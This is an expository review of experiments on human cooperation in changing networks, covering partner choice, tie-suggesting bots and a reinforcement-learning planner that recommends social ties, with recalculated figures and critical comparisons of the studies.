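Under the harsher payoffs, deletions rose to 22% of changes, and cooperation came close to 100% and lasted longer, even though exploited players now lost five times as much, which could have discouraged people from cooperating. In seven of nine games, cooperation exceeded 90% in nine of the twelve rounds. Letting players change all 23 of their possible ties each round worked no better than letting them change five, so a shortage of chances to cut ties had not been holding cooperation back.

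Players who can change only a few ties have a reason to drop a defector before seeking a new cooperator only if *c*, the amount saved, exceeds *b* − *c*, the amount gained. In the game that McKee and colleagues and Shirado and Christakis used, both amounts are five cents. Their players didn't face this trade-off directly, because the computer offered them one pair at a time. Outside such games, people have limited time for managing their relationships, so few may follow a system's advice to drop free riders who are only a minor nuisance.

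### How quickly ties should change

Pacheco and colleagues' model suggested that changing partners would increase cooperation only if ties changed fast enough. The 2011 experiment seemed to confirm this, since cooperation was sustained when 30% of pairs could change their ties but not when 10% could. Wang and colleagues found no such threshold. One change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly, and faster rates brought diminishing gains.

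Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, found a third pattern. They recruited 1,529 people, none of whom played more than once, for 90 games averaging seventeen players. The costs, benefits and random choice of pairs were the same as in 2011, but the team tested nine rates, letting from 0% to 100% of pairs change each round. Cooperation began at about 65% at every rate. It held up best when 70% of pairs could change, and declined again at 100%.

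Ties between cooperators and defectors explain these results. When few pairs could change their ties each round, players had few ties and accepted almost any new one, including ties to defectors. As they acquired more, they became choosier. When about 70% of pairs could change, cooperators could cut ties to defectors faster than defectors could form ties to new cooperators. When every pair could change every round, defectors kept coming back because nobody could refuse a new tie, and cooperators who couldn't get rid of them started to defect.

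The percentages make the experiments hard to compare, because 10% of pairs gives each person more choices in a large group than in a small one. In a group of twenty, each person belongs to nineteen pairs and makes the decision in half of the pairs the computer selects. The next table converts the percentages into choices per person.

| How ties could change | Choices per person per round | Cooperation |
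|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of pairs, group of 20 | about 1 | declined |
| Random 30% of pairs, group of 20 | about 3 | stayed high |
| Random 70% of pairs, group of 17 | about 6 | held up best of nine rates |
| All pairs, group of 17 | 8 | declined |
| Players choose partners, one change every third round | about 0.3 | well above fixed networks |
| Players choose partners, five changes every round | 5 | 80–100% until near the end |

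Players who could pick their own partners benefited more from an average of one choice every three rounds than players with random offers did from one choice every round. I'd expect this, because a random offer is often useless. A player who wants to drop a defector may instead get an offer about a cooperator they already have a tie to.

Wang and colleagues also credit the rule that both people must consent to a new tie, which stops defectors from forcing ties on cooperators. Shirado and colleagues agree that their own results would probably have differed under such a rule, and add that Wang and colleagues' players had more practice. Because the two designs differ in all of these ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

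There is probably no single best rate for letting people change partners. Shirado and colleagues attach importance only to cooperation peaking at an intermediate rate, not to the exact figure of 70%. The more useful lesson for a planner may be that a few well-chosen changes can do more than many random ones. Shirado and Christakis later opened only 5% of pairs to change per round, a lower rate than the one that failed to sustain cooperation in 2011.

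### Bad examples spread more easily than good ones

Jordan and colleagues analysed the 2011 data to see what made players switch between cooperating and defecting. They wanted to test whether players imitate their neighbours or cooperate to attract better ones.

In the fixed and slowly changing networks, defectors were more likely to start cooperating if more of their neighbours cooperated. In the quickly changing network, defectors were at first fairly likely to switch regardless of what their neighbours did. Their neighbours' cooperation began to matter only from about the fifth round, when few new ties were forming. Players who had just gained many new neighbours were also less influenced by what their neighbours had done. Both findings fit the idea that players cooperate to attract partners while new ones are available, and afterwards reciprocate their neighbours' behaviour.

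Defection was contagious throughout in every network. This surprised Jordan and colleagues, who had expected cooperators in a fast network to keep cooperating, cut their ties to defectors and wait for better partners. However, players could cut a tie only when the computer offered the chance but could always defect, and many may have preferred to retaliate at once.

The two effects also differ in size. Jordan and colleagues estimated that, across the three networks, a cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about fifteen times as high when all neighbours defected as when all cooperated. A defector's odds of switching to cooperation were only about three and a half times as high when all neighbours cooperated as when all defected.

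Shirado and colleagues found the same imbalance with different players. A cooperator had an even chance of switching to defection when the share of cooperating neighbours fell to 41.7%, while a defector had an even chance of switching to cooperation only when that share reached 86%.

Their fitted curves alone reproduce the usual decline in cooperation. If everyone in a group saw the average share of cooperators around them and switched at these rates, cooperation would fall from 65% to below 20% within fifteen rounds. This rough calculation ignores differences between people, and Shirado and colleagues noticed that some players defected however others responded. Still, it shows why a system can't simply spread cooperators around as good examples, since on average a cooperator surrounded by defectors is more likely to switch than a defector surrounded by cooperators.

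Showing players what their neighbours earn may help defection spread. Earlier experiments on fixed networks had found that defection spread but cooperation did not, and Jordan and colleagues suspect this was because players could see that defectors earned more. Rand and colleagues argued in 2014 that players may need to see earnings for a favourable network to help. These views are compatible because, when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators, so seeing earnings gave players little reason to defect.

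### Reputation and separate choices

Melamed and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, let some players make a separate choice for each partner instead of the usual single choice for all neighbours. They also separated the ability to change partners from knowledge of how others had behaved, which earlier experiments had combined. The whole project had 2,675 participants. According to Northwestern University's summary, the main experiment assigned 1,979 of them to sixteen conditions.

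Cooperation was high in changing networks even when players knew nothing about other people's reputations. Reputations influenced whom players chose, but didn't raise cooperation overall. This may be because people learn from experience how their own neighbours behave and leave those who don't cooperate, even if they know nothing about the strangers who might replace them. Another experiment, *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, gives reputation a much larger role, so it remains unclear how much reputation matters.

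Melamed and colleagues also found that when players could treat each partner differently, fixed networks produced as much cooperation as changing ones. Part of the advantage of rewiring in the other experiments may therefore come from the rule that players must treat all their neighbours alike. Outside the laboratory, people can often stop doing favours for one acquaintance while staying generous to the rest, so a planner's rewiring may increase cooperation less there. Shared goods such as a clean kitchen or river are an exception, because people cannot easily withhold their contribution from just one person.

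### Where changing partners failed or helped only some

Moving away from defectors can be less effective than cutting ties with them. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid with empty spaces and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the edge got tired of being cheated. Moving changes all of a player's neighbours, good and bad, while cutting a tie can remove one defector and keep everyone else.

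In most of the rewiring experiments, players are also told for free what a potential partner has just done. *Know Thy Neighbor*, a 2014 experiment, showed that cooperation in changing networks can suffer when players have to pay for this information. People outside the laboratory usually have to spend time or effort to learn how a stranger behaves, so experiments that provide the information for free may overstate how much people would cooperate on their own. The 2014 result also suggests a use for a system that already has accurate information about how people behave.

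People also differ in how they respond to partner choice. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (2017) tested whether changing networks lead selfish people to cooperate strategically or mainly help those who already care about others. The experimenters classified participants as egoistic or prosocial before the game and found that the benefits were concentrated among the prosocial ones, who attracted and kept more cooperative partners. A group of egoists may therefore gain little from a system that makes it easier to change partners.

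Partner choice can also widen gaps in wealth. In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, an experiment with 1,080 people, participants tried to form ties with the rich and made costlier contributions to richer partners in order to keep them, which increased inequality across the whole group. A planner that tracked only the number of cooperative acts would miss this effect. The rate at which ties change also seems to matter. *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality* reports better results for both wealth and equality when that rate is moderate.

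### Hesitation as a signal

If people differ this much, a planner would benefit from knowing who is about to change their behavior. In *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, Zhu (2026) tested whether the time people take to decide predicts such changes. The data came from an older experiment with 1,462 people in 80 ten-round games. Each round, the computer gave 30% of pairs the chance to change their ties, and new ties required both sides to agree. The players made 13,560 choices between cooperating and defecting, typically taking about four seconds for each.

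Zhu reasons that people decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when they are torn, so slow deciders should be easier to sway towards the other choice in the next round. The data support this. Taking about 2.7 times as long to decide was associated with 44% higher odds of cooperating in the next round among defectors and 24% lower odds among cooperators. These figures adjust for the round, the behaviour of a player's neighbours and each person's general willingness to cooperate.

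Decision time also predicted who accepted new ties. Fast defectors were more willing than slow ones to accept any new neighbour. Fast cooperators were less willing than slow ones to accept a defector, but the two groups did not differ in their willingness to accept another cooperator.

Zhu suggests that such findings could help a system choose which cooperators and defectors to bring together. They also point to a problem with relying on volunteers. The defectors most eager for new ties are the least likely to start cooperating, and the cooperators most willing to accept them are the most likely to stop, so offers open to everyone would tend to produce the worst combinations. To make better matches, a system would have to persuade hesitant defectors and committed cooperators, the people most inclined to refuse. Zhu didn't test any such intervention, and the link between hesitation and later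 choices is only a correlation.

### Small stakes and clean breaks

Several teams have found that strangers cooperate more, and for longer, when they can choose their partners, at least under some rules. The games had small stakes. The online players in Rand and colleagues' 2014 experiment, for example, received $3 for taking part and won another 93 cents on average.

Cutting a tie in these games also costs only the money that would have passed along it. Players are anonymous, have no shared past and will not meet afterwards. Leaving a friend or a colleague can mean losing mutual friends, hurting someone or making an enemy, and people might tolerate much free riding to avoid that. But they also have more to lose if others leave them, so the threat of being left could be stronger outside the laboratory. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

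These experiments also don't show whether people would accept advice about their ties. In the 2011 and 2013 games, a computer chose at random which pairs could change their ties, but it didn't advise the players on what to do.

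## Experiments with bots that suggest ties from inside a group

The idea of putting bots into human groups came from work on coordination rather than cooperation. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, placed three bots in online groups of twenty whose members each had to pick a colour that none of their neighbours had. Pay depended on how quickly the whole group finished, so nobody gained by holding out. The bots saw only their neighbours' colours. When they held the best-connected positions and picked a random colour 10% of the time, they cut the median solution time by more than half.

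Shirado and Christakis then tested whether simple bots could reduce free riding. They recruited 1,024 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online jobs, and divided them into 64 groups of sixteen. Each group played the network cooperation game for 30 rounds, with eight groups in each version of the experiment. Players earned $9.50 on average, about ten times as much as the online players in Rand and colleagues' 2014 experiment.

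### Sixteen bots with one tie each

Most of the groups took part in an experiment with up to sixteen bots, one attached to each player throughout the game. Each player began with four or five human neighbours and one bot. In all but one version, the bots cooperated in every round.

On top of the 5% of pairs that the computer opened to changes each round, each bot made one extra offer to its own neighbour, who could turn it down. This raised the number of choices from about 0.4 to about 1.4 per person per round. Three types of bot made different offers:

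- Random bots offered to make or break a tie with someone, whatever that person had done.
- Introducing bots offered a new tie to someone who had just cooperated.
- Cutting bots offered to end a tie to someone who had just defected.

The bots made these offers to cooperators and defectors alike.

| Version | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 30 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
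| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% | −28.7 |
| Random bots | 67.2% | 68.1% | +0.9 |
| Introducing bots | 69.9% | 31.7% | −38.2 |
| Cutting bots | 60.4% | 79.4% | +19.0 |

The groups with cutting bots finished 43 points above the groups without bots, but much of that gap may be unrelated to whom the bots singled out. Groups with random bots, which gave people just as many extra offers, finished only 11 points below the groups with cutting bots. More chances to change partners were enough to prevent most of the decline, presumably because players used them sensibly.

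The starting rates also complicate the comparison. Players made their first choice before any bot had made an offer, so the groups with cutting bots started low by chance. The average start across all 48 groups in the six main versions was 68.2%, and measured from that average, cooperation would have risen 11 points instead of 19. With only eight groups per version, the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction is more certain, because cooperation followed a significantly better trend with cutting bots than in any other version. *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset* (Shirado, 2020) contains the raw data and code, so others can check the analysis.

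### Why cutting ties helped and introductions did not

Shirado and Christakis attribute the results to how each offer changed people's neighbourhoods. In their data, people were less likely to cooperate when they had more neighbours, and more likely to when more of those neighbours cooperated.

A cooperator with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, earns 30 cents a round and pays 25. If the player cuts a tie to one of the two defectors, the cost falls to 20 cents with income unchanged, and the share of cooperating neighbours rises from 60% to 75%. If an introducing bot instead connects the player to another defector, the cost rises to 30 cents, leaving no profit, and the share falls to 50%.

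Gaining or losing a cooperating neighbour made much less difference. An extra cooperating neighbour encourages a person to cooperate but also makes cooperating more expensive, and the two estimated effects nearly cancelled out. A defector who accepted an introduction to a cooperator therefore had little more reason to cooperate than before, while the cooperator had less.

A new tie needed only one side's consent, so introducing bots could also connect defectors to people who would have refused them. The same bots might do less harm if both sides had to agree. Even with one-sided consent, introducing bots were not clearly worse than no bots. In the team's regression, a player's odds of cooperating fell by about 12% per round with introducing bots and about 13% without bots, but rose by about 9% with cutting bots.

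This account rests partly on correlations, because the experimenters randomly assigned the type of bot but not each player's neighbourhood. It also doesn't establish why some defectors began to cooperate. Losing ties may have frightened them, removed neighbours who set a bad example, or made cooperation cheaper. A defector whose only remaining neighbour was the bot could cooperate for five cents a round and look like a better partner the next time someone could form a tie.

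Ostracism also hurt the group at first, because the tie-cutting bots reduced the number of ties and therefore how many people each cooperator could help. Players later formed new ties, and by the last round their networks were about as dense as those in groups without bots. Cooperators also became more clustered and gradually came to earn more than defectors, which happened in none of the other versions.

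### Bots that only set an example

In two other versions, the bots made no offers and either cooperated in every round or played tit-for-tat. Cooperation declined almost as fast as it did without bots.

The payoffs may explain this result. A bot that always cooperates pays its neighbour ten cents a round whatever the neighbour does. A tit-for-tat bot pays only if the neighbour cooperated in the previous round, but this incentive is too small, because a player with four human neighbours and a bot saves 25 cents by defecting and loses only ten cents from the bot in the next round. The bots here were also added to players' human ties instead of replacing human neighbours, as they did in Fu and colleagues' model, so players still had as many people to pay for and as many defectors around them.

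Other experiments with cooperative bots have had mixed results. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on mixed groups, a few undercover cooperators can raise cooperation if they are spread widely through the network. In another experiment, people knew that some players were bots but not which ones, and cooperation rose only slightly and only among the bots' direct neighbours. Stinginess may be more useful than generosity. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* tests the idea that a bot at the centre of a network can help by sharing nothing, because people then turn to one another.

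### One bot with a mixed strategy

The other 128 people played in eight groups with a single bot, which began with five ties, about as many as an average player. Shirado and Christakis gave it a rule based on what they had learned from the sixteen-bot groups:

1. If a neighbour defected in the last round, the bot drops that neighbour and connects to a randomly chosen cooperator.
2. If a neighbour cooperated but has defectors among their own neighbours, the bot offers the neighbour a chance to cut the tie to one of them.
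3. If a neighbour cooperated and has only cooperating neighbours, the bot offers them a tie to another cooperator.

Cooperation developed significantly better than in the groups without bots, and cooperators again formed clusters. Early on, the bot mostly changed its own ties to find cooperators, then began advising the people it had found. By the later rounds, more than half of its actions were introductions, which had failed when bots made only introductions from the start. The bot had also moved to the edge of the network, where the players were keeping up cooperation largely by themselves.

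Shirado and Christakis credit the bot's ability to adapt to the situation. The single bot also offered cooperators only to other cooperators who had no defecting neighbours, whereas the introducing bots had offered them to everyone, including defectors. Its introductions therefore linked people who had both just cooperated, and exposed neither to a free rider.

The bot needed an accurate record of what its neighbours, and their neighbours, had just done, but no training or map of the network. It also needed a way to find cooperators elsewhere in the group, which was easy in a game run by a computer. An ordinary member of a community would often have neither such a record nor a way to find cooperators.

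It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the advice. The bot also gave each of its neighbours ten cents a round and stopped paying defectors by cutting ties with them, and no version of the experiment tested this behaviour without the suggestions. Both kinds of bot were compared with the same eight groups without bots, so an unusually steep decline in cooperation in a few of those groups would make both look better. Cutting off a persistent defector could also raise the measured rate of cooperation without changing anyone's behaviour, because players with no neighbours made no choice in that round. This could not happen in the sixteen-bot groups, where everyone always had a bot as a neighbour.

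### When players knew about the bots

In most of these games, nobody told the players that some of their neighbours were bots. Eight more groups played with cutting bots after learning which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. Shirado and Christakis found that the bots still worked, but eight groups are too few to rule out that telling players made the bots moderately less effective. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the single bot or with the other kinds of offer.

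Knowing about bots has had worse effects in other experiments. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, told 4,171 people that their partner was either a bot or a human. People who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated less, both with that partner and with the human they met next. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* reports that people gave less help in networks they knew to contain bots, largely because they thought bots deserved it less. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an earlier two-player experiment in which bots were better than humans at eliciting cooperation but lost this advantage once people knew they were playing with bots.

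These findings may be compatible, because players in Shirado and Christakis's game could not withhold ten cents from a bot without also withholding it from their human neighbours. A similar restriction applied in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), where three people and one bot contributed to a common fund. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, and labelling the bot as human or AI made no difference. Disclosure could matter more where people can respond to each contact separately.

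The players also had little need to trust the bots' advice, because with each offer they saw whether the other person had just cooperated, how many neighbours that person had, and how many of those neighbours were cooperating. On a platform where users can't check such facts, they would have to trust the system.

### Does the result hold up?

No one seems to have directly replicated either experiment. McKee and colleagues came closest, building a planner with a similar rule as a comparison for one they had trained by reinforcement learning. The rule-based planner recommended that cooperators cut ties to defectors, then that cooperators connect to one another, along with some random suggestions. In eleven groups, cooperation still declined, reaching 61.2% after fifteen rounds, compared with 42.8% in static networks. Separating cooperators from defectors slowed the decline again but didn't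 raise cooperation above its starting level. The trained planner did raise it above that level, while being more conciliatory towards defectors.

The two tests differ in several ways, any of which could matter. McKee and colleagues' games were half as long, and their planner was outside the group, so no bots gave out money every round. So far, only one team has found evidence that a rule of this kind can increase cooperation rather than just preserve it.

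Shirado and Christakis list other open questions, including how accurate a bot's information must be and what would happen if people could choose separately whether to cooperate with each partner. Separate choices made rewiring less important in Melamed and colleagues' experiments, and they might also make bots that cut ties unnecessary. Accuracy matters because the bots assessed players on a single round, so they could not distinguish someone who had just defected in retaliation from a habitual free rider. The players were strangers with names like "j2" and had no way to explain their choices.

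### Suggestions without bots, and bots without suggestions

In *Nudging cooperation among agents in an experimental social network* (Jensen, Busch and colleagues, 2023), 100 Copenhagen students played a game in four sessions of 25. In each round, every player needed information that one other player held, and had to pay to ask for help or to answer. In two sessions, stars marked six suggested contacts for each player during the first five rounds. After 51 rounds, average profits in those sessions were nearly twice as high as in the other two, and about half of the requests still went to the suggested contacts long after the stars had disappeared.

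Jensen and colleagues attribute the higher profits to people sending more messages, not to the structure of the network. The stars apparently did not raise profits by marking better partners. With only two sessions of each kind, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a recommender may sometimes help just by prompting people to reach out.

Bots can also compete with humans for ties. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people. A player could entrust ten points to one of two candidates, and the chosen candidate received triple that amount and decided how much to return. Some candidates were bots running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In the first experiment, bots in mixed groups returned 19 points on average, and humans returned 11. Players who didn't know which candidates were bots chose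 bots and humans about equally often, and gave humans some of the credit for the bots' generosity.

In a later experiment, labels at first discouraged people from choosing bots. They chose bots 36% of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 53% for humans. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. The human candidates responded by returning less. A bot that joins a group to strengthen ties between people could therefore replace some of those ties, particularly if it is always generous and everyone knows it. Shirado and Christakis's single bot avoided this by moving to the edge of the network.

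Jiang and colleagues' bots could also talk, and promised players a return before the players chose, whereas Shirado and Christakis's bots could only make offers for players to judge. According to *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), experiments that combine AI agents with changing networks have mainly used such simple bots. A language model could argue for dropping a particular neighbour, and people might then follow advice they would have rejected on the facts alone.

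## The experiment with a planner trained by reinforcement learning

Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' rules by hand, whereas McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind let a planner develop its own rule through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The planner made suggestions to simulated players, received a numerical reward that depended on the results, and gradually shifted towards the kinds of suggestion that led to higher rewards. The team then tested the planner on real people.

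### Practice on simulated players

Reinforcement learning takes far more games than real groups can play. Each training run lasted up to 50 million rounds, or about 3.3 million fifteen-round games. Participants in the real games earned $11.79 on average, so running that many games with sixteen people each would have cost more than $600 million.

McKee and colleagues therefore built simulated players and fitted them to the choices of real people who had played without the trained planner. Each simulated player has a fixed disposition, θ, drawn at random from a bell curve, which makes some players more willing to cooperate than others. In the first round, only disposition matters. From the second round on, a player with *k* neighbours, *m* of whom cooperated, cooperates with probability

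*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = β₀ + β₁*k* + β₂*m* + β₃(*m*/*k*) + θ.

The player is equally likely to cooperate or defect when *z* is 0, and more likely to cooperate when *z* is higher. The four β values are the same for everyone.

To illustrate the rule, suppose that β₀ = −2, β₁ = −0.3, β₂ = 0.3, β₃ = 4 and θ = 0. These are not the fitted values, but their signs match the pattern in Shirado and Christakis's data. Each cooperating neighbour then adds 0.3 and subtracts 0.3, so the result depends only on the share of neighbours who cooperate and the number who defect.

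| Cooperating neighbours | Defecting neighbours | *z* | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.3 | 79% |

A defector with three neighbours who all cooperate will probably cooperate in the next round, but one with four cooperating and four defecting neighbours probably won't. Connecting the second defector to another cooperator raises the chance of cooperating only from 23% to 27%, while cutting the ties to the four defecting neighbours raises it to 88%.

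The last two rows show how gaining a defecting neighbour affects a cooperator whose existing neighbours all cooperate. The chance of cooperating again falls from 88% to 74% for a cooperator with five existing neighbours, but only to 79% for one with ten. Under this rule, well-connected cooperators are the least likely to stop cooperating when introduced to a defector.

Disposition can outweigh all of this. A player with θ = −3 and three cooperating neighbours would cooperate only 27% of the time.

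The simulated players also accept each suggestion with one of four fixed probabilities, depending on whether the suggestion is to make or break a tie and whether the other player just cooperated. Because the probabilities are fixed, bad advice from the planner doesn't make players less likely to accept its later suggestions.

The simulated players also don't think about the future, so a defector who loses a tie responds to the remaining neighbours without fearing the loss of more ties. The planner therefore couldn't learn whether threats work. It could only learn to put players into neighbourhoods where people tend to cooperate, which may be one reason it treated defectors more gently than the hand-written rules did.

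### How the planner learned

The planner is a graph neural network, a type of AI model designed for data about networks. It keeps numbers for each player, each pair of players and the whole group. It updates these numbers twice by combining those of connected players, then calculates, for each pair, the probability of recommending a change. It has no memory of earlier rounds, so it can identify a habitual free rider only from that player's latest choice and lost ties.

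The network also estimates how much reward the rest of the game will bring. The training method, called advantage actor-critic, compares this estimate with the reward the players go on to earn. The planner becomes more likely to make the same suggestions in similar situations if the players do better than expected, and less likely if they do worse. Without the comparison, training would reinforce suggestions just because they were made to groups that would have done well anyway.

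The planner's reward combined the players' capital (the money they had accumulated) with the quality of the recommendations, rather than measuring only the share of players who cooperated. This could affect how the planner treats defectors. Even a tie between a cooperator and a defector adds five cents a round to the group's total, so a planner rewarded for capital can increase its reward by creating such ties, even if no defector ever starts cooperating.

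McKee and colleagues trained thirty copies of the planner from different random starting points. All of them learned similar policies, so the strategy was not a chance result of one training run. The team chose one of the successful copies to test on people.

Planners trained this way can control things other than ties. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues use one to allocate resources to people, who can either give something back or keep the proceeds.

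### The test with real groups

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They had to answer three questions about the rules correctly before they could play, and about a quarter failed. The rest played fifteen rounds in groups of sixteen.

McKee and colleagues compared the trained planner with static networks and two other planners. One picked 30% of all pairs at random each round and suggested making a tie if the pair had none or breaking it if they had one. The other was the rule-based planner described earlier, which the team called cooperative clustering.

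| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 | Change per round in the odds of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (static network) | 11 | 42.8% | −21% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% | −12% |
| Cooperative clustering | 11 | 61.2% | −7% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% | +4% |

Cooperation started at 69.5% on average across the four conditions. Groups with the trained planner finished about 8 points above that average and about 35 points above groups with static networks, so most of the planner's advantage came from preventing the usual decline in cooperation. The rise was small but statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 7% per round. The trained planner did significantly better than each of the alternatives.

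The simulated players were based on data from the other three conditions, so those groups must have played before the trained planner existed. Differences between earlier and later volunteers could explain part of the gap. But in follow-up experiments with new volunteers, cooperation rose again under a similar planner and collapsed under two different ones, so it is unlikely that the later volunteers were simply more cooperative.

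### What the planner recommended

The planner's advice depended heavily on what the two players in a pair had just done. The next table shows how often it suggested a change when one was possible.

| Last choices in the pair | Suggested making a missing tie | Suggested breaking an existing tie |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

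Early in the game, the planner suggested many new ties between cooperators and defectors. Later, it suggested fewer of these and recommended breaking more of the existing ones. The average defector received 1.4 suggestions per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four.

McKee and colleagues also report how many times each kind of pair came up. The counts total 23,400, exactly the number of pairs in thirteen groups over fifteen rounds, so the planner considered all 120 pairs in every round. Multiplying the counts by the percentages gives about 35 suggested changes per round, almost the same as the random planner's 36. The trained planner therefore did better because of which changes it suggested, not how many.

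The same counts show what the networks looked like, averaged over the whole game.

| | Average cooperator | Average defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating neighbours | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Defecting neighbours | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| All neighbours | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| Share of neighbours who cooperate | 82% | 84% |

About 77% of all possible ties existed at any time, and in several groups every member was at some point tied to every other. Cooperators and defectors had almost the same share of cooperating neighbours. This agrees with McKee and colleagues' finding that assortativity was close to zero under the trained planner but significant under cooperative clustering.

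The planner made cooperators better connected than defectors without separating the two groups. By the last round, cooperators had about six more ties than defectors. The networks had a densely connected core and a loosely connected periphery, whose members had ties mainly to the core. On average, cooperators made up 96.7% of the core and defectors 61.2% of the periphery. By round 10, the typical defector had few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators.

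Shirado and colleagues' 2013 experiment suggests why this arrangement could sustain cooperation. In that experiment, defectors had an even chance of switching to cooperation when 86% of their neighbours cooperated, and cooperators had an even chance of switching to defection when 41.7% did. Under the trained planner, the average defector's share of cooperating neighbours was close to 86%, and the average cooperator's was far above 41.7%. If players responded the same way, many defectors would have switched within a round or two, while most cooperators would have kept cooperating.

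Sorting players into separate clusters doesn't work, because it leaves defectors with few cooperating neighbours to respond to. Mixing cooperators and defectors evenly works only if cooperators are already a large majority. About 70% of the players cooperated at the start, so it's not clear that the same policy would work in a group that began with 30%.

### Defectors kept earning more

Previous experimenters had assumed that cooperation needs to be profitable, and that excluding defectors helps by making defection less profitable. The advantage of defecting gradually disappeared under the cooperative-clustering planner. Under the trained planner, defectors' average payoff never fell below cooperators', but more people cooperated.

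As a rough estimate from the average neighbourhoods above, a cooperator received 10.2 × $0.10 = $1.02 a round and paid 12.4 × $0.05 = $0.62, leaving about $0.40. A defector received about $0.75 and paid nothing. About $0.11 of the cooperator's payments each round went to defecting neighbours who gave nothing back, so the planner's leniency toward defectors cost the cooperators in the core money.

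These results don't fit the models in which players copy whoever earns most. In the active-linking model described earlier, with the same ratio of benefit to cost, cooperation can't spread if 45% or more of cooperator-defector pairs have a tie. Under the trained planner, 67% of these pairs had one. Players who copy the highest earners would have copied the defectors, but the participants cooperated more.

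McKee and colleagues conclude that short-term financial calculation only partly explains people's choices, and suggest that fairness and a wish to conform also mattered. That seems plausible for someone whose neighbours nearly all cooperate. But the averages do not rule out a financial motive, because they include people who had just defected for the first time and still had all the ties they had acquired as cooperators. A first defection from the core is very profitable, but someone who kept defecting would lose many of those ties and might earn much less.

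The groups also had very little inequality compared with those in the other conditions. Although defectors earned nearly twice as much per round as cooperators, most people cooperated most of the time and therefore had similar incomes. Defectors also had fewer ties, which limited their earnings. With the average cooperator's neighbours, a defector would have received $1.02 a round instead of $0.75. Because the team measured inequality relative to total wealth, a given gap counted for less in these groups, which were richer than most of the others.

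### Three simpler planners

A neural network's success can be hard to explain because its calculations are too complicated to follow. McKee and colleagues built three more planners and tested them on another 624 people to find out why the original had succeeded.

The "encouragement" planner used a short table of probabilities, rather than a neural network, to copy the patterns in the trained planner's advice. Its recommendations depended only on what the two players had just done and which round it was. For example, the probability that it recommended breaking a tie between a cooperator and a defector rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. In fourteen groups, the odds of cooperating rose by about 4% per round, the same as with the trained planner, and the social networks again had a core-periphery structure.

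A group that wants to know what such a system is doing could read the table and discuss it, which it couldn't do with the weights of a neural network. The table shows that the planner did not need hidden knowledge about individual players, although McKee and colleagues found that the neural network did keep track of how cooperative each person was.

The other two planners tested whether dense networks alone had raised cooperation. A "neutral" planner matched the trained planner's number of ties but ignored who had cooperated. In its twelve groups, the odds of cooperating fell by about 16% per round. The last planner connected people as much as possible, which made the networks even denser. In its thirteen groups, the odds fell by about 40% per round, much faster than in static networks.

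The payoffs would suggest this result. In a group of sixteen where everyone is tied to everyone else, cooperating costs $0.75 a round and every defector profits from every cooperator. If players are also advised to restore any ties they break, they cannot easily escape the defectors. The dense networks under the trained planner were probably more a result of cooperation than a cause of it, since the planner kept adding ties between people who had both just cooperated.

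McKee and colleagues say these experiments help to confirm that an encouraging approach is enough to raise cooperation. The evidence supports this for the policy as a whole, which connects cooperators to one another, separates defectors from one another, and changes its advice about mixed pairs over time. But none of the three planners changed just one of these parts. The experiments therefore don't show how well the policy would have worked if it had kept defectors away from cooperators from the start and otherwise stayed the same.

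### Why introductions failed in one experiment and worked in another

Shirado and Christakis had tested whether giving defectors more cooperating neighbours would encourage them to cooperate, and found that cooperation fell by 38 points. The trained planner also introduced defectors to cooperators, but cooperation rose. Both experiments used groups of sixteen and the same costs and benefits, so neither group size nor payoffs can explain the difference.

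The most likely explanation is that the trained planner, besides introducing defectors to cooperators, helped them get away from their defecting neighbours, whereas the introducing bots left those ties in place. The planner suggested about seventeen new ties and eighteen cuts per round. The bots made about sixteen introductions per round and never suggested cutting a tie. With the bots, the only chances to cut came from the six or so pairs that the computer opened at random, of which about two had a tie at the start. Under the illustrative choice rule, losing defecting neighbours has a large effect, while being introduced to a cooperator has little.

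This also helps explain why Shirado and Christakis's cutting bots raised cooperation, while the cooperative-clustering planner, which followed a similar idea, only slowed its decline. The cutting bots advised everyone, including defectors, to drop ties with defectors. The clustering planner separated defectors from cooperators but did not deliberately separate defectors from each other.

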